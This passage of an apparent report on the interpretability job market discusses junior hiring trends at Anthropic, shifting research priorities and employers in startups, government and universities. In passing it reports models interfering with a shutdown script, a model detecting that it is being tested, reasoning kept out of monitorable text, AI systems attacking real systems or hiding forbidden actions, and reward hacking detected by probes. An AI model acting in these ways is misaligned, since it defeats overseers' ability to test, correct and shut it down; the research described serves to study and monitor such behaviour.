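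The most detailed evidence of how this affects hiring comes from Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that as the company's use of agents grew, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical hires between 2025 and mid-2026, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour staff worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

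Anthropic appears to have more junior technical staff than before, even though their share has fallen. While the company tripled in size, the technical share of its workforce fell from 61% to 56%, so its technical departments grew to about 2.75 times their earlier size (3 × 56 ÷ 61). The number of junior technical staff would then have risen by about 80% (2.75 × 14 ÷ 21 ≈ 1.8), although the periods behind these figures don't match exactly. New hiring looks worse for juniors, because their share of hires fell by two thirds and the company would have had to triple its technical hiring just to recruit as many of them as before.

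According to Token Runner, roughly one in three of the company's managers running machine-learning teams and one in five of those running software teams said in an April 2026 survey that AI had led them to recruit fewer people. Most managers were looking for different skills. Wilmers and colleagues found that they put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge and implementation.

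The study's findings suggest why agents give experienced people an advantage. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for someone to respond, so human attention limited how much they could do. The share of work spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A new colleague with good judgement can direct their own agents, but one who needs supervision takes up more of a senior researcher's attention.

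Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar argument in an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. He said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "returns on intuition" had increased. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but now they can use Claude.

Anthropic pays senior people in its Residency the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for its fellows. The Residency doesn't require a background in machine learning, because Anthropic thinks the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most.

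Other employers told Teichman much the same. Senior engineers noticed and fixed badly designed code from an agent, whereas junior engineers often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. Employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years.

The Anthropic figures call for caution because Anthropic sells the agents whose effects it was measuring. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock-market listing. The study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, but they weren't randomly assigned to these groups. The study also covers all technical departments, and interpretability may differ from product engineering.

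Agents could also help juniors. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 staff. Many said they could do tasks outside their usual expertise and learned faster with AI. A fellow who can run ten experiments in the time one used to take might develop judgement sooner. But some respondents worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to check an agent's work, and a beginner who relies on agents may never acquire those skills.

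Nobody has measured which effect is larger for interpretability researchers. If employers keep hiring fewer juniors, fewer people will gain the experience needed to manage a team or mentor fellows later. An employer can make up for this by hiring people whom others have trained, but that doesn't add experienced people to the field.

### New research priorities and the jobs they create

Employers have also changed what they want interpretability researchers to work on. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven co-authors announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI is safe and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress with experiments.

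A project that Nanda described to Wiblin illustrates this. Researchers had found that some models interfered with a script that would shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an early sign of self-preservation. One of Nanda's colleagues began by reading a model's written reasoning and found that it treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When the team added a sentence to the prompt saying that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing, the interference stopped completely.

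The team never had to look inside the network, so skill with sparse autoencoders would have made no difference. Someone hired to do this work needs to form a hypothesis, choose the simplest test and stop when the question is answered. Nanda added that people outside the large companies could do the same kind of research on open models, which is useful for fellows who want to show an employer what they can do.

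Other problems require access to a model's internals. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his thinking. The model could sometimes detect when researchers were testing it, which made its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore studied the model's internal representation of being tested and what happened when they suppressed it.

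Anthropic's team has since changed direction as well. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to aim to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and working out how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind's shutdown project worked because researchers could read the model's reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less reliable, employers will need more people who can monitor activations directly.

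Lindsey also points to cases where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and the team has put significant effort into finding out. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment.

These priorities favour somewhat different applicants. A monitor has to run on a model in use without using much compute, so building one takes more software engineering than explaining a single circuit in a small model. An incident investigator has to reach a defensible conclusion quickly and explain it to people outside the field. Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, so the older skills remain relevant, but fellows who have only reverse-engineered small models may find fewer suitable jobs.

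A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought this way of choosing research was a mistake, because important discoveries often come from curiosity, and Newton or Darwin could hardly have predicted how their work would change the world. If the commenter is right, the field needs some employers who will pay for research without an obvious use. When the two best-known company teams both turn to practical problems, universities and independent nonprofits have to fund a larger share of that research.

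The change also makes jobs harder to count. An engineer who puts an activation monitor into a product may work on a security or deployment team, and a member of an interpretability team may spend months reading models' written reasoning. Anyone repeating the 2025 count would have to decide whether to include each of them.

### Startups, government institutes and universities

Startups were already a large part of the interpretability job market in 2025, so looking only at the large AI companies makes the market seem worse than it is. Some startups can pay for research by selling products. Goodfire, for example, sells interpretability software for language models, life sciences and robotics. Its customers may want to understand a biological model without being interested in AI safety, so its hiring depends less on safety donors.

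Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) has 18 authors, all from the company, which suggests a substantial research staff, though the number isn't a headcount. The team trained probes to detect when a model is cheating to earn a reward instead of doing its task. This resembles the monitoring work that Anthropic now wants, so experience at one employer should help people get a job at another.

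Government institutes hire for similar work. A former MATS fellow leads the UK AI Security Institute's model transparency team, which published the institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on how to tell what an AI system is doing. The institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI develops. This gives it a reason to keep employing people who can work with a model's internals, but its funding depends on political decisions rather than sales.

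Universities probably provide many of the jobs missing from the count. Michael Hanna, for example, continued his interpretability research at the University of Amsterdam after his Anthropic fellowship. But many university posts are doctoral places, which last a few years and need a supervisor. Doctoral students stay in the field and gain experience, then look for jobs too.

The number of jobs depends partly on how many fellows the programs train, because some fellows go on to found organisations that employ others. About 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. In interpretability, the effect was still small in 2025. Timaeus and Decode Research, which both have former MATS fellows among their founders, had 10 of the 122 interpretability FTEs.
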